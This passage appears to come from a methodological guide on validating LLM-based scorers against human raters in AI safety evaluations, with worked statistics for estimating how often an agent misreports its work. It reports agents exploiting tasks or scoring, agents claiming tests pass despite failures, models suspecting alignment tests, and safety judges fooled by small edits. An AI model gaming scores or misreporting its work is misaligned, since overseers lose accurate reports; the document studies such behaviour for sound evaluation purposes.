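People should still audit the script by reading some runs that it marked as mismatches and some that it didn't, because even a simple rule can fail in ways its author didn't expect. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to work out why models had lost marks on six physics benchmarks. One question asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer of √6P/18, but the benchmark's rule-based grader gave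 the model zero. Among the cases the physicists audited from the two benchmarks that relied on such graders, grading mistakes were the main reason for lost marks.

An agent may also pass a check without doing the task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting the task or the scoring, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Auditors should therefore check how an agent passed as well as whether it passed.

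### Claims that depend on human judgement

Logs don't show whether a summary would mislead a user. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) note in *AltRA-Test* that many AI tasks have no ground truth to check labels against, and that human judgement defines the correct label for those tasks.

Most questions about harm, honesty and appropriateness depend at least partly on people's expectations. Whether an agent skipped a test is a fact, but whether its summary should have mentioned this depends on what users expect to hear. If nearly all users feel misled when they learn of the omission, a scorer that passes the summary is wrong, however good its reasoning looks. The scorer may predict users' reactions very well, but the team can only find that out by asking some users.

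Ordinary users can't judge everything, though. If the agent writes "I fixed the memory leak", it takes a programmer to tell whether that's true. The team could have a programmer decide whether the statement is false and users decide whether it would have mattered to them. In mental health, the experts are clinicians. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which accompanies a $5 million grant programme, asks researchers to involve clinical and other experts, particularly in cases on the border between pass and fail.

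*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have adopted model judges too quickly. Its evidence includes two studies of safety judges. In one, small changes to harmful outputs led judges to classify up to 100% of them as harmless. In the other, adding an apology to an unsafe text could have the same effect. The 100% is a worst case from a deliberate attack, so it is a poor guide to a judge's ordinary error rate. But an agent trained to score well might learn similar tricks without anyone intending it.

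Chehbouni and colleagues' more basic objection applies to human labels as well. Researchers usually defend a model judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings, which only helps if the ratings measured the right thing. They examined three papers that used SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of news summaries, to test model judges on fluency. The original raters had compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. The later papers had judges score summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and only one paper gave its judge the original definition of fluency. It's hard to know what a correlation between such different measurements would mean.

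This is a reason to improve human labelling, since replacing the raters with a model wouldn't fix a vague definition. Chehbouni and colleagues also see good uses for model judges, including sparing people from labelling traumatic material.

### When people are the weaker judges

Critics of human labelling can point out that models now outperform people at some of the work raters do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems that physicists had solved. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, got 98% right. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers found that two questions didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers' grading key accepts the different choices the agents made. With a stricter key, an agent could have lost marks for a defensible answer.

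Ansari and colleagues found many more faults in other expert-written tests. On CMT-Benchmark, which has 50 questions about the physics of materials, their auditors repaired 29 questions or reference answers and dropped one more question. GPT-5.6 Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader.

On four of the other benchmarks, the auditors examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. They could therefore find correct answers that the benchmark had marked wrong, but not wrong answers that it had marked correct, so some of the corrected scores may be too high. The auditors also saw the model's answers, and a confident derivation might have persuaded some of them. Even so, a question is worth rechecking when the model's answer differs from an expert's.

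In the misreporting study, the scorer may flag a failed test on page 40 that a tired rater missed. When the scorer and a rater disagree, a second rater can check the transcript for evidence without knowing which label came from the scorer. The second rater should also check some cases where they agreed, because checking only disagreements would reveal human mistakes that hurt the scorer's results but miss those that helped them. The team should keep the original labels and report the results with and without the corrections.

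Unlike the answers to many safety questions, the tension in a rope doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so a model can prove an expert wrong about it. A model can also show a rater that the agent skipped a test, but it can't prove that users don't mind that it did.

### Testing whether a model can replace raters

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a way to decide when a model can take over from human raters. They leave out one rater at a time and ask whether the model agrees with the remaining raters about as well as the missing one did:

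1. At least three people label the same random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels them too.
2. The researchers set one rater aside. For each item, they calculate what share of the other raters agree with that person, and what share agree with the model.
3. They calculate the percentage of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the percentage on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
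4. They test whether the model's percentage is significantly higher than the person's minus an allowance, ε. If it is, the model beats that rater.
5. They repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose three raters label 100 transcripts. The first rater agrees with the other two more closely than the model does on 15 transcripts, and the model agrees with them more closely on 7. They tie on the other 78. The rater therefore does at least as well as the model on 93% of transcripts, and the model does at least as well as the rater on 85%, which gives the rater a lead of 8 percentage points. If ε is 0.2, the model beats this rater, because a true lead of 20 points would be very unlikely to produce these results. If ε is 0.1, the model doesn't beat the rater, because the true lead could easily be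 more than 10 points.

The allowance, ε, reflects how much money and effort the model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. These defaults give a model the most leeway where it would replace experts, which is often where mistakes do the most harm. But the researchers accept any value a team can justify, and they list how serious mistakes would be among the possible reasons. A team with a safety claim should probably choose a small ε, and it should choose it before seeing the labels.

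Rare behaviour can make the test far too easy. Suppose 4 of 100 transcripts contain misreporting and all three raters label every transcript correctly. A scorer that never flags anything ties with each rater on 96 transcripts and loses on 4. Even with ε at 0.1, it still counts as beating all three raters and passes. Calderon and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. The 4 misreporting transcripts would then count as much as the other 96 together, and the scorer would fail. But the result would depend heavily on those 4 transcripts, so the team would need more transcripts that contain misreporting.

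A team could also pass the test by recruiting careless raters, who are easy for a model to outperform. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to describe the raters and report how well they agreed. If only one expert is available, researchers can instead test whether the model matches that expert better than non-experts do.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models on ten datasets. With no worked examples in the prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the datasets. No model passed on the other two, which both contained expert ratings of text written by models. Results also varied within one dataset, in which experts had rated replies to queer teenagers seeking emotional support. All six models could replace the experts in judging whether a reply was sensitive, but none could on four of the other nine questions, which often required more understanding of the teenager's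 situation. A safety team should therefore test each part of its rubric separately.

Newer models still often fail this kind of test. Omar and colleagues, three of whom designed the original test, developed a version that works when different people label different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement among the three falls. By default, a model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%) with the default prompt and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

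The failures include tasks close to safety work. With the default prompt, no model passed on the hate speech or persuasion datasets. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, human agreement was only 0.20 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Replacing one person's label with a model's lowered it further for 10 of the 11 models. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that people share too little judgement for a model to preserve.

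The test seems to work where the correct labels are known. On a set of photos with established labels, it passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

Passing the test can save a team from labelling thousands of further items, but the team needs human labels to run it. The result also applies only to items like those in the sample. And because the test measures agreement with people, it can't reveal a mistake that the model and the raters share.

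### Intent that no rater can see

Human labels may not help when a claim is about what the agent intended. Suppose the agent writes "all tests pass" below a log that shows two failures. It may have intended to deceive the user, misread the log, or learned in training to end tasks with that phrase. Even if ten raters agreed that it lied, they would all be guessing from the same transcript.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) examine this problem for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing a detector for it requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith et al. argue that the field doesn't yet have them.

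One reason is that a learned habit can look like a plan. Smith and colleagues use the analogy of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened.

Role-play is another reason for people to do the labelling. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing a novel. When researchers asked it who would probably write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have been playing a part, like an actor speaking false lines on stage, rather than deceiving anyone.

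A prompt can also change what a model believes, as far as anyone can tell from its behaviour. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to get any other answer from it. Gemini's false answer may therefore not have been a lie.

If an agent writes in its reasoning that it plans to hide the failures, raters can label the transcript as deceptive with some confidence. The absence of such a statement is only weak evidence of honesty, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Raters who relied on the reasoning alone would label deceptive transcripts as honest whenever the agent didn't write down its intent to deceive.

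OpenAI describes a test in which the evaluator Apollo led GPT-5.5 to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. A rater who saw only the answers couldn't have known this, and even with the reasoning, it's unclear how the model would have behaved without that suspicion.

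Smith and colleagues rely on conceptual arguments and a few case studies with 2025 models, so they don't show that measuring intent is impossible. They recommend changing the situation and watching how the model responds. The team could run the same tasks twice, once with a user who says they will check the log and once with a user who says they won't. If the agent misreports far more often to the second user, misreading the log becomes a poor explanation. The agent could still have learned a habit that depends on what the user says, so the team would need further variations to tell a habit from a plan.

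The team avoids most of this difficulty by defining misreporting as giving a report that would leave the user with a false belief about the work. Raters can judge that from the transcript, but the team then can't use words such as "lied" or "concealed" when it publishes the result.

### What raises the requirement

A team that starts using a model's labels after the model passes the replacement test may still need to go back to human raters later.

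A new agent may fail in ways that the January raters never saw. A new language raises the same problem. Anthropic notes that slang, coded terms and cultural norms differ between regions, which affects both what users write and what a good response looks like. A scorer that reliably distinguishes a polite hedge from an evasion in English may not do so in Japanese.

The team should also collect new human labels if the company trains its next agent on the scorer's outputs, since judges tend to favour models trained that way.

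If the team rewrites the rubric, the scorer needs a new test, and some of the old human labels may no longer apply. For example, if the new rubric counts omissions as misreporting, raters have to reread at least the transcripts they previously passed.

A scorer alone cannot show that a risk is absent. If the scorer flags none of the 10,000 runs, the agent may never misreport, or it may misreport in a way the scorer cannot recognise. People then have to label a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, which can show only that misreporting is rarer than some limit.

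Whether people must do the labelling depends mostly on the decision that the result will inform. During development, a wrong label might waste a few days of the team's work, so model labels are usually good enough for comparing this week's agent with last week's. Before a release, a mistake could affect every user, so the team should have people label a fresh sample even if the scorer has passed every earlier test.

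### What official bodies and companies ask for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It calls this one of the most important procedural differences between human and automated grading. It also recommends periodic human review. This guidance is only advice, and the misreporting study falls outside its formal scope.

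NIST's draft AI 800-2 is also voluntary. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, and it asked the public when these benchmarks are more or less useful than other methods.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more closely tied to the law. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act obliges companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and following the code is one way to show compliance. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Network's summary doesn't mention human labels, but a company would struggle to demonstrate validity with a scorer that nobody had compared with human judgement.

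The two AI companies' documents are recommendations to outside researchers. OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim they are testing, to review samples from every assessment they run for problems such as cheating, and to report how confirmed cases changed the score. It doesn't specifically ask for human labels, and it leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment or a model's tendencies.

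In its grant criteria, Anthropic asks researchers to calibrate graders against expert labels, report the agreement, read a sample of transcripts, and consider scoring with a different model from the ones being tested. The criteria also list common faults, including a lack of human validation and using models to grade themselves or related models. These criteria could affect who gets a grant, but they don't bind Anthropic in its own evaluations.

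### Matching the claim to the labels

The team can take the claim it hopes to publish, find the closest one below, and check whether it has the labels that claim requires. If it doesn't, it can collect them or publish a weaker claim. "Raters" here means people who work without seeing the scorer's verdicts and who meet the other conditions for independence.

| Claim | Adequate source of labels | Wording the labels support |
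|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated test result contradicts the log. | A script, if people have audited a sample of its verdicts | "The stated result contradicted the log in 3% of runs." |
| The scorer catches a certain kind of fault. | The planted fault, once someone has confirmed that it is there | "The scorer caught 92% of the faults we planted." |
| The scorer flags a certain share of runs. | The scorer alone | "The scorer flagged 5% of runs. No person has checked these labels." |
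| The agent's reports mislead users. | Raters, or a model that has passed a replacement test on similar transcripts | "Raters judged 4% of reports misleading under our rubric", or the same sentence with the model named |
| The agent's technical or medical statements are wrong. | Experts in the subject, with a second look at disputed cases | "Experts judged 6% of the statements false." |
| The agent doesn't misreport. | Raters who label a random sample, including unflagged runs | "Raters found no misreporting in 300 random runs", with an upper limit on the true rate |
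| The agent intends to deceive. | No label based on the transcript alone, though experiments and written reasoning can provide evidence | "The agent made more false reports when users said they wouldn't check." |

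## How many human labels are needed, and can machine labels stretch them?

Suppose the team draws 500 of the new model's 10,000 transcripts at random, and raters find misreporting in 20 of them. The frozen scorer flagged 16 of those 20 and 24 of the other 480, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 95%. It flagged 800 of all 10,000 transcripts, or 8%. The team wants to know what share of runs contain misreporting, how precise its estimate is, and whether the scorer's results on the 9,500 unlabeled transcripts can make that estimate more precise. The calculations below treat the raters' labels as correct.

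### From the flagged share to the true rate

The scorer flags some transcripts that contain misreporting and some that don't, so

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Solving this for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from a screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends it for language-model judges. With the team's numbers, it gives a misreporting rate of (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%, which is about 400 of the 10,000 runs. The scorer correctly flags 320 of them and wrongly flags 480 honest runs, so its precision is only 40%. If the team had published the flagged share of 8%, it would have reported twice the true rate.

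Honest runs outnumber the others by 24 to 1, so a small error in specificity has a large effect:

| Specificity | Corrected prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 1.4% | 14% |
| 95% | 4.0% | 40% |
| 97% | 6.5% | 65% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 70% or 90% instead of 80%, the corrected prevalence would be 4.6% or 3.5%.

To estimate specificity to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, the team needs about 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 456 transcripts that raters have confirmed as honest. It has 480, which is just enough. But as the table shows, an error of two points in either direction still leaves a prevalence range of 1.4% to 6.5%. Estimating specificity to within one point would take about 1,825 honest transcripts and narrow that range to 2.7–5.3%.

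The correction becomes less reliable as its denominator, known as Youden's J, shrinks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J before trusting any corrected figure. The team's J is 0.75, so an error of one point in specificity moves the estimate by about 1.3 points. With a J of 0.1, the same error would move it by nearly 10. In one of Fiedler's tests, a judge marking a model's answers to biology questions had a J of 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero, so no formula could recover much from its marks. The correction also fails if the scorer's error rates on the labelled transcripts don't hold for the rest, for example because those came from a different model.

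### Rare cases and the rule of three

The team's estimate of sensitivity depends on just 20 transcripts. The scorer caught 16 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%, so it may miss anywhere from about 6% to 44% of misreporting. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within ten points, the team would need about 62 cases of misreporting, which means labelling about 1,540 random transcripts. To get within five points, it would need about 246 cases and over 6,000 transcripts.

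A perfect result on a small sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the scorer catches all of 60 cases, its true miss rate could still be nearly 5%. With a miss rate of exactly 5%, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Statisticians use the rule of three for such results: if something doesn't happen in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n.

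The rule also applies to claims that an agent doesn't misreport. If raters find no misreporting in 300 random runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would have to read 3,000 runs and find none.

### Why not just count?

The team could also ignore the scorer and use only the human labels. Raters found misreporting in 20 of 500 random transcripts, or 4%, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the same 4% from the same 500 labels, but with a margin of about 2.8 points. Its margin is wider because it uses the labels only to estimate the scorer's error rates, not to estimate directly how common misreporting is.

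*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calculates when the correction gives a more precise estimate than counting the human labels alone, assuming the judge can label unlimited transcripts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% when half the items are positive. By the same formula, both must be at least about 97% when only 4% are positive. None of the seven judges the paper tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot responses.

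The paper also suggests dividing the labels unevenly between positive and negative items to shorten the interval. Its formula would have the team label about 74 transcripts with misreporting and 426 without. That wouldn't help much, because over 80% of the uncertainty comes from specificity. The team would also first have to find the 74 transcripts with misreporting.

The correction is more useful when prevalence changes. Suppose the team labels transcripts in January, when 4% contain misreporting, and the rate rises to 10% by June. If the scorer's error rates haven't changed, it will flag 12.5% of the June transcripts. The correction will convert that to the true rate of 10%, while an estimate from the January count alone would still be 4%.

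### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine machine and human labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. They start with the machine's average and use the human labels to measure how far off it is:

estimate = machine average on the unlabelled items + average of (human label − machine label) on the labelled items.

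Count misreporting as 1 and its absence as 0. Among the team's 500 labelled transcripts, the difference is +1 for each of the 4 cases the scorer missed, −1 for each of its 24 false alarms, and 0 for the rest. The average is −20/500, or −4 points. If the scorer flags 8% of the unlabelled transcripts, the estimate is 8% − 4% = 4%. With n labelled and N unlabelled items, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the machine labels / N).

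The second term is small when N is large, so precision depends mainly on how often the scorer and the raters disagree.

The interval remains valid even if the scorer is inaccurate, but it gets wider. In its basic form, the method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population, which random sampling ensures. It also assumes that nobody built the scorer using these data, which is one more reason to freeze it first. If the team reused its January labels in June, the first assumption would fail. The method would subtract January's 4-point correction from June's 12.5% and give 8.5% instead of 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the method's estimate of an average is an old one, which survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

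Machine labels don't always reduce the number of human labels needed. When a behaviour is rare, this basic version beats counting roughly when the scorer's mistakes are rarer than the behaviour. The team's scorer is wrong on 5.6% of transcripts, and only 4% contain misreporting. The margin is therefore about 2.1 points, worse than the 1.7 from counting.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight, λ, that reflects how informative the machine labels are:

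estimate = human average + λ × (machine average on the unlabelled items − machine average on the labelled items).

Setting λ to 0 gives the plain count, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value for the team is about 0.37. Suppose the scorer had flagged 9.2% of the labelled transcripts but 8% of the others. The labelled sample would then probably contain slightly too many cases of misreporting, so the method would lower the raters' figure by 0.37 × 1.2, or about 0.4 points. The tuned version has a margin of about 1.5 points, which makes the team's 500 labels about as precise as 690 labels would be with the plain count.

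Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods mathematically in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that even the original version has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, they also showed that the tuned version is as precise as the best possible estimator, provided the labelled items are a random sample and nothing else is known about them.

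*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) tested the tuned method on R-Judge, a safety benchmark in which experts had labelled 568 conversations as risky or safe. The judge rated about 65.5% of them risky, and the experts 52.5%. The researchers hid all but 100 expert labels and estimated the risky share, repeating this 1,000 times. Depending on how they chose the 100 conversations, the estimates were as precise as 143 to 157 expert labels would have given without the judge. The intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should have, while intervals based on the judge alone almost never did. Because about half of these conversations were risky, the test provides little evidence about behaviour as rare as the team's.

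### The twice-the-data limit

It would be natural to expect that a good enough estimator could make a few labels do the work of thousands. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this is usually impossible with random sampling. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. They showed that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

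1 / (1 − ρ²),

however many items the judge labels. They then proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 whenever the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model gets a good score. In that case, machine labels can at best double the value of the human ones.

In a safety evaluation, the model's score is the share of its runs that are safe. The new model reports honestly in 96% of runs, but the scorer agrees with the raters on only 94.4%. Because agreement is below the model's score, the limit applies, and machine labels can at most double the effective number of human labels. The team's ρ² is about 0.29, which lowers that maximum to about 1.4 times. The limit is harder to avoid as models get safer. If a model is safe in 99.9% of runs, a scorer has to agree with people on more than 99.9% of them before it could more than double the data.

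For this team, reducing false alarms would help more than reducing misses. If the scorer caught every case of misreporting but its specificity stayed at 95%, the gain would still be less than 1.8-fold. If its sensitivity stayed at 80% and its specificity rose to just over 98%, the gain would be more than twofold.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible gains on two benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench. With yes-or-no labels, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below two. The models tested were from 2024, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates. It therefore still applies to better judges if the models they evaluate improve as well. Gains above two are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, checking whether an agent ignored a failed test may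 be far easier than fixing the code.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same relationship into a planning formula. If a study would need n* human labels without a judge, and the judge scores N items, the number of human labels it needs is about

n = n* × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n*/N),

where R² is an estimate of ρ² from a pilot study. In one of Kim's examples, a study that would need 200 human labels can manage with 65, because R² is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 items. With the team's R² of 0.29 and 10,000 transcripts, about 360 labels would do the work of 500. A million more transcripts would bring that down only to about 353. If the pilot overestimates R², the team will end up with too few labels.

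### Labelling more of the flagged transcripts

The limit applies to random samples, and the team can do better by choosing which transcripts to label. Suppose it draws 160 at random from the 800 flagged transcripts and 340 from the 9,200 unflagged ones. Raters would find misreporting in about 64 of the first group and 3 of the second. That is 67 out of 500, or 13.4%, which is far higher than the rate across all 10,000 transcripts because the team oversampled flagged ones.

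To correct for this, the team weights each label by the number of transcripts it represents, which is 1 divided by the transcript's chance of selection. Each flagged transcript in the sample had a 1 in 5 chance, so it represents 5. Each unflagged one represents 9,200 / 340, or about 27. The estimated total is 64 × 5 + 3 × 27 = 401, which again gives 4%. With these weights, the sample can serve as the representative sample that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends.

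Here is how the methods compare when each uses 500 human labels:

| Method | Margin of error | Worth this many random human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±2.8 points | about 190 |
| Prediction-powered inference, original | ±2.1 points | about 330 |
| Counting the raters' labels | ±1.7 points | 500 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±1.5 points | about 690 |
| Sampling more flagged transcripts, with weights | ±1.1 points | about 1,200 |

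The last method gains most because it uses the scorer's flags to choose which transcripts the raters label. Misreporting appears in 40% of flagged transcripts, so each label there resolves a lot of uncertainty, and in fewer than 1% of unflagged ones. The split of 160 and 340 is close to the best one for these rates. The team wouldn't know the rates exactly in advance, but splitting the 500 labels evenly would still make them worth over 1,000.

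The unflagged transcripts still need a good share of the labels, because flagged ones can't show what the scorer missed. If people labeled 490 flagged transcripts and only 10 unflagged ones, each unflagged label would represent 920 transcripts, and finding one case among those 10 would raise the estimate by 9.2 percentage points.

The better split cuts the margin of error on precision from about 15 points to 8, but the team still learns little about sensitivity. Finding 3 cases in 340 unflagged transcripts is compatible with anywhere from about 17 to 235 misses among the 9,200. Even if the estimate of 320 caught cases were exact, sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 95%, a range hardly narrower than the one from the random sample. If raters had found no misses in the 340, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of about 80 misses among the 9,200, so sensitivity could be as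 low as 80%.

### Using scores instead of flags

If the scorer gives each transcript a score from 0 to 100, the team can look for misses where they are most likely, such as just below the threshold. It can sort the transcripts by score into groups, called strata, and sample from each.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps and what more elaborate methods add. The researchers used three sets of human preferences between responses, and a set of answers from 19 systems, which raters had checked against cited evidence. Because every item already had a human label, they could hide the labels, reveal only those a method selected, and compare its estimate with the true average.

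They found it hard to improve on a simple method that divides the items into ten groups by score, samples each group in proportion to its size, and weights each group's average human label by that size. With a quarter of the items labelled, adding the best fixed prediction-powered correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5.3%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores.

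Sampling some groups more heavily sometimes helped a lot more, but it could also make estimates worse when the scorer was confident and wrong. Suppose the scorer gives very low scores to 5,000 transcripts, and the team labels only ten of them because they look safe. Each label then represents 500 transcripts. If the agent sometimes misreports in ways the scorer doesn't recognise, those cases will be in this group, and the team will either miss them or greatly overestimate how many there are.

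Liu and colleagues also tried using a first batch of labels to decide how to allocate the rest. A cautious version reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems whose evidence raters had checked, but it helped in only one of eight configurations on the preference data. For the 19 systems, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 88% to 94% of the time, partly because the first batch affected both the choice of later labels and the final estimate.

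They therefore recommend proportional sampling within score groups as a starting point. That advice suits their data better than the team's, because proportional sampling would use about 460 of the team's 500 labels on unflagged transcripts. The team has good reason to sample flagged transcripts more heavily, but it should use development data to decide how many transcripts to label from each group, fix those numbers before labelling, and keep a substantial share of the labels for transcripts the scorer scores as safe.

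Grouping by task can also help. In another of Kim's examples, a judge predicts human ratings well on one half of 1,000 items (R² of 0.8) and poorly on the other (0.3). The most efficient design needs 33 human labels from the first half and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. A badly chosen split needs 195 for the same precision.

### Setting the number

The team should first decide how precise its answer has to be. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels, so getting from ±1.1 points to ±0.5 would take over 2,000 labels even with the best method in the table. If the team only needs to know whether misreporting is above or below 10%, 500 labels are plenty.

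The corrections also need a minimum number of labels. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 in each group for the standard formulas, and bootstrap methods, which resample the data many times, as a fallback. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that these corrections became unstable below 200 expert labels. For rare behaviour, the number of cases probably matters more than the number of labels. The team's 340 unflagged transcripts are well above both minimums but contain only three cases.

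When labels are very scarce, the team could add outside knowledge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. For example, if the team had good evidence that specificity was between 94% and 96%, it could rule out many of the values consistent with its own labels. Using such limits introduces some bias, which could be large if the limits are wrong.

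The margin also depends on what the claim covers. NIST's *New Report* (2026) separates performance on a fixed set of test questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If raters labelled all 10,000 transcripts, the team would know the rate in those runs without sampling error, but the rate in future runs of the same kind would still be uncertain by about 0.4 points. Repeated runs of the same task add to this uncertainty. If the 500 labelled transcripts came from 50 tasks, and the agent either always or never misreported on a given task, the team would have only 50 independent observations, and its margin of error for new tasks would be about three times as wide as the simple formula suggests.

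If the team keeps measuring after release, checking an ordinary 95% interval every week and raising an alarm the first time it looks bad, a false alarm becomes almost certain with enough checks, as Merad and colleagues point out. Their software instead uses confidence sequences, intervals designed to stay valid however often someone checks them. They tested this with simulated batches of 500 items, 50 of which had human labels.

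Human labels are still needed after the scorer has done well for a while. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which studies how to rank models as new judgements come in, proves that reliable results require continued human sampling when the scorer is imperfect. A better scorer reduces the number of human labels needed per batch, but that number could fall towards zero only if the scorer were perfect.

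## How should disagreement between human raters be reported?

The team's estimate of 4% comes from 20 transcripts out of 500. The calculations so far have treated the raters' labels as correct, but raters sometimes disagree. Suppose two raters read all 500 transcripts. They agreed that 14 contained misreporting and disagreed about another 12. A third rater read those 12 and judged that 6 contained misreporting, bringing the total to 20.

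The rate would have been 2.8% if the team had counted only the transcripts that both raters flagged, and 5.2% if it had counted every transcript that either rater flagged. A reader who sees only the 4% can't tell how much of it depended on the third rater, so the team should also report the disagreement.

### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. The team's raters agreed on 488 of 500 transcripts, or 97.6%, but two raters who each flagged 4% of transcripts at random would still agree on about 92%. *Beyond kappa* (1999), a review of agreement measures, calls percentage agreement clearly inadequate because it ignores agreement by chance.

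Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own rate of flagging but flagged transcripts at random. The first rater flagged 4.2% of transcripts and the second 3.8%. By chance they would both flag 0.042 × 0.038 of them and both pass 0.958 × 0.962, so they would agree on 92.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.976 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.69.

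Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all the labels in the study would differ. Because alpha pools the labels, it works with any number of raters, even if each of them labelled only some of the items. It can also treat some disagreements as larger than others. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, for example, a 4 and a 5 would count as closer than a 1 and a 5.

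Gwet's AC1 has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible labels, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters call unsafe. This estimate can't exceed 50%, whereas kappa's can approach 100%. According to *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Gwet thought that kappa's higher values came from an incorrect method of calculating chance agreement.

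| Measure | Number of raters | Missing labels | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Uses only items that both raters labelled | Treats a near miss as a full disagreement |
| Cohen's kappa | Two (Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more) | Uses only items that both raters labelled | Needs a weighted version |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes |
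| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Yes | Needs a related measure, AC2 |

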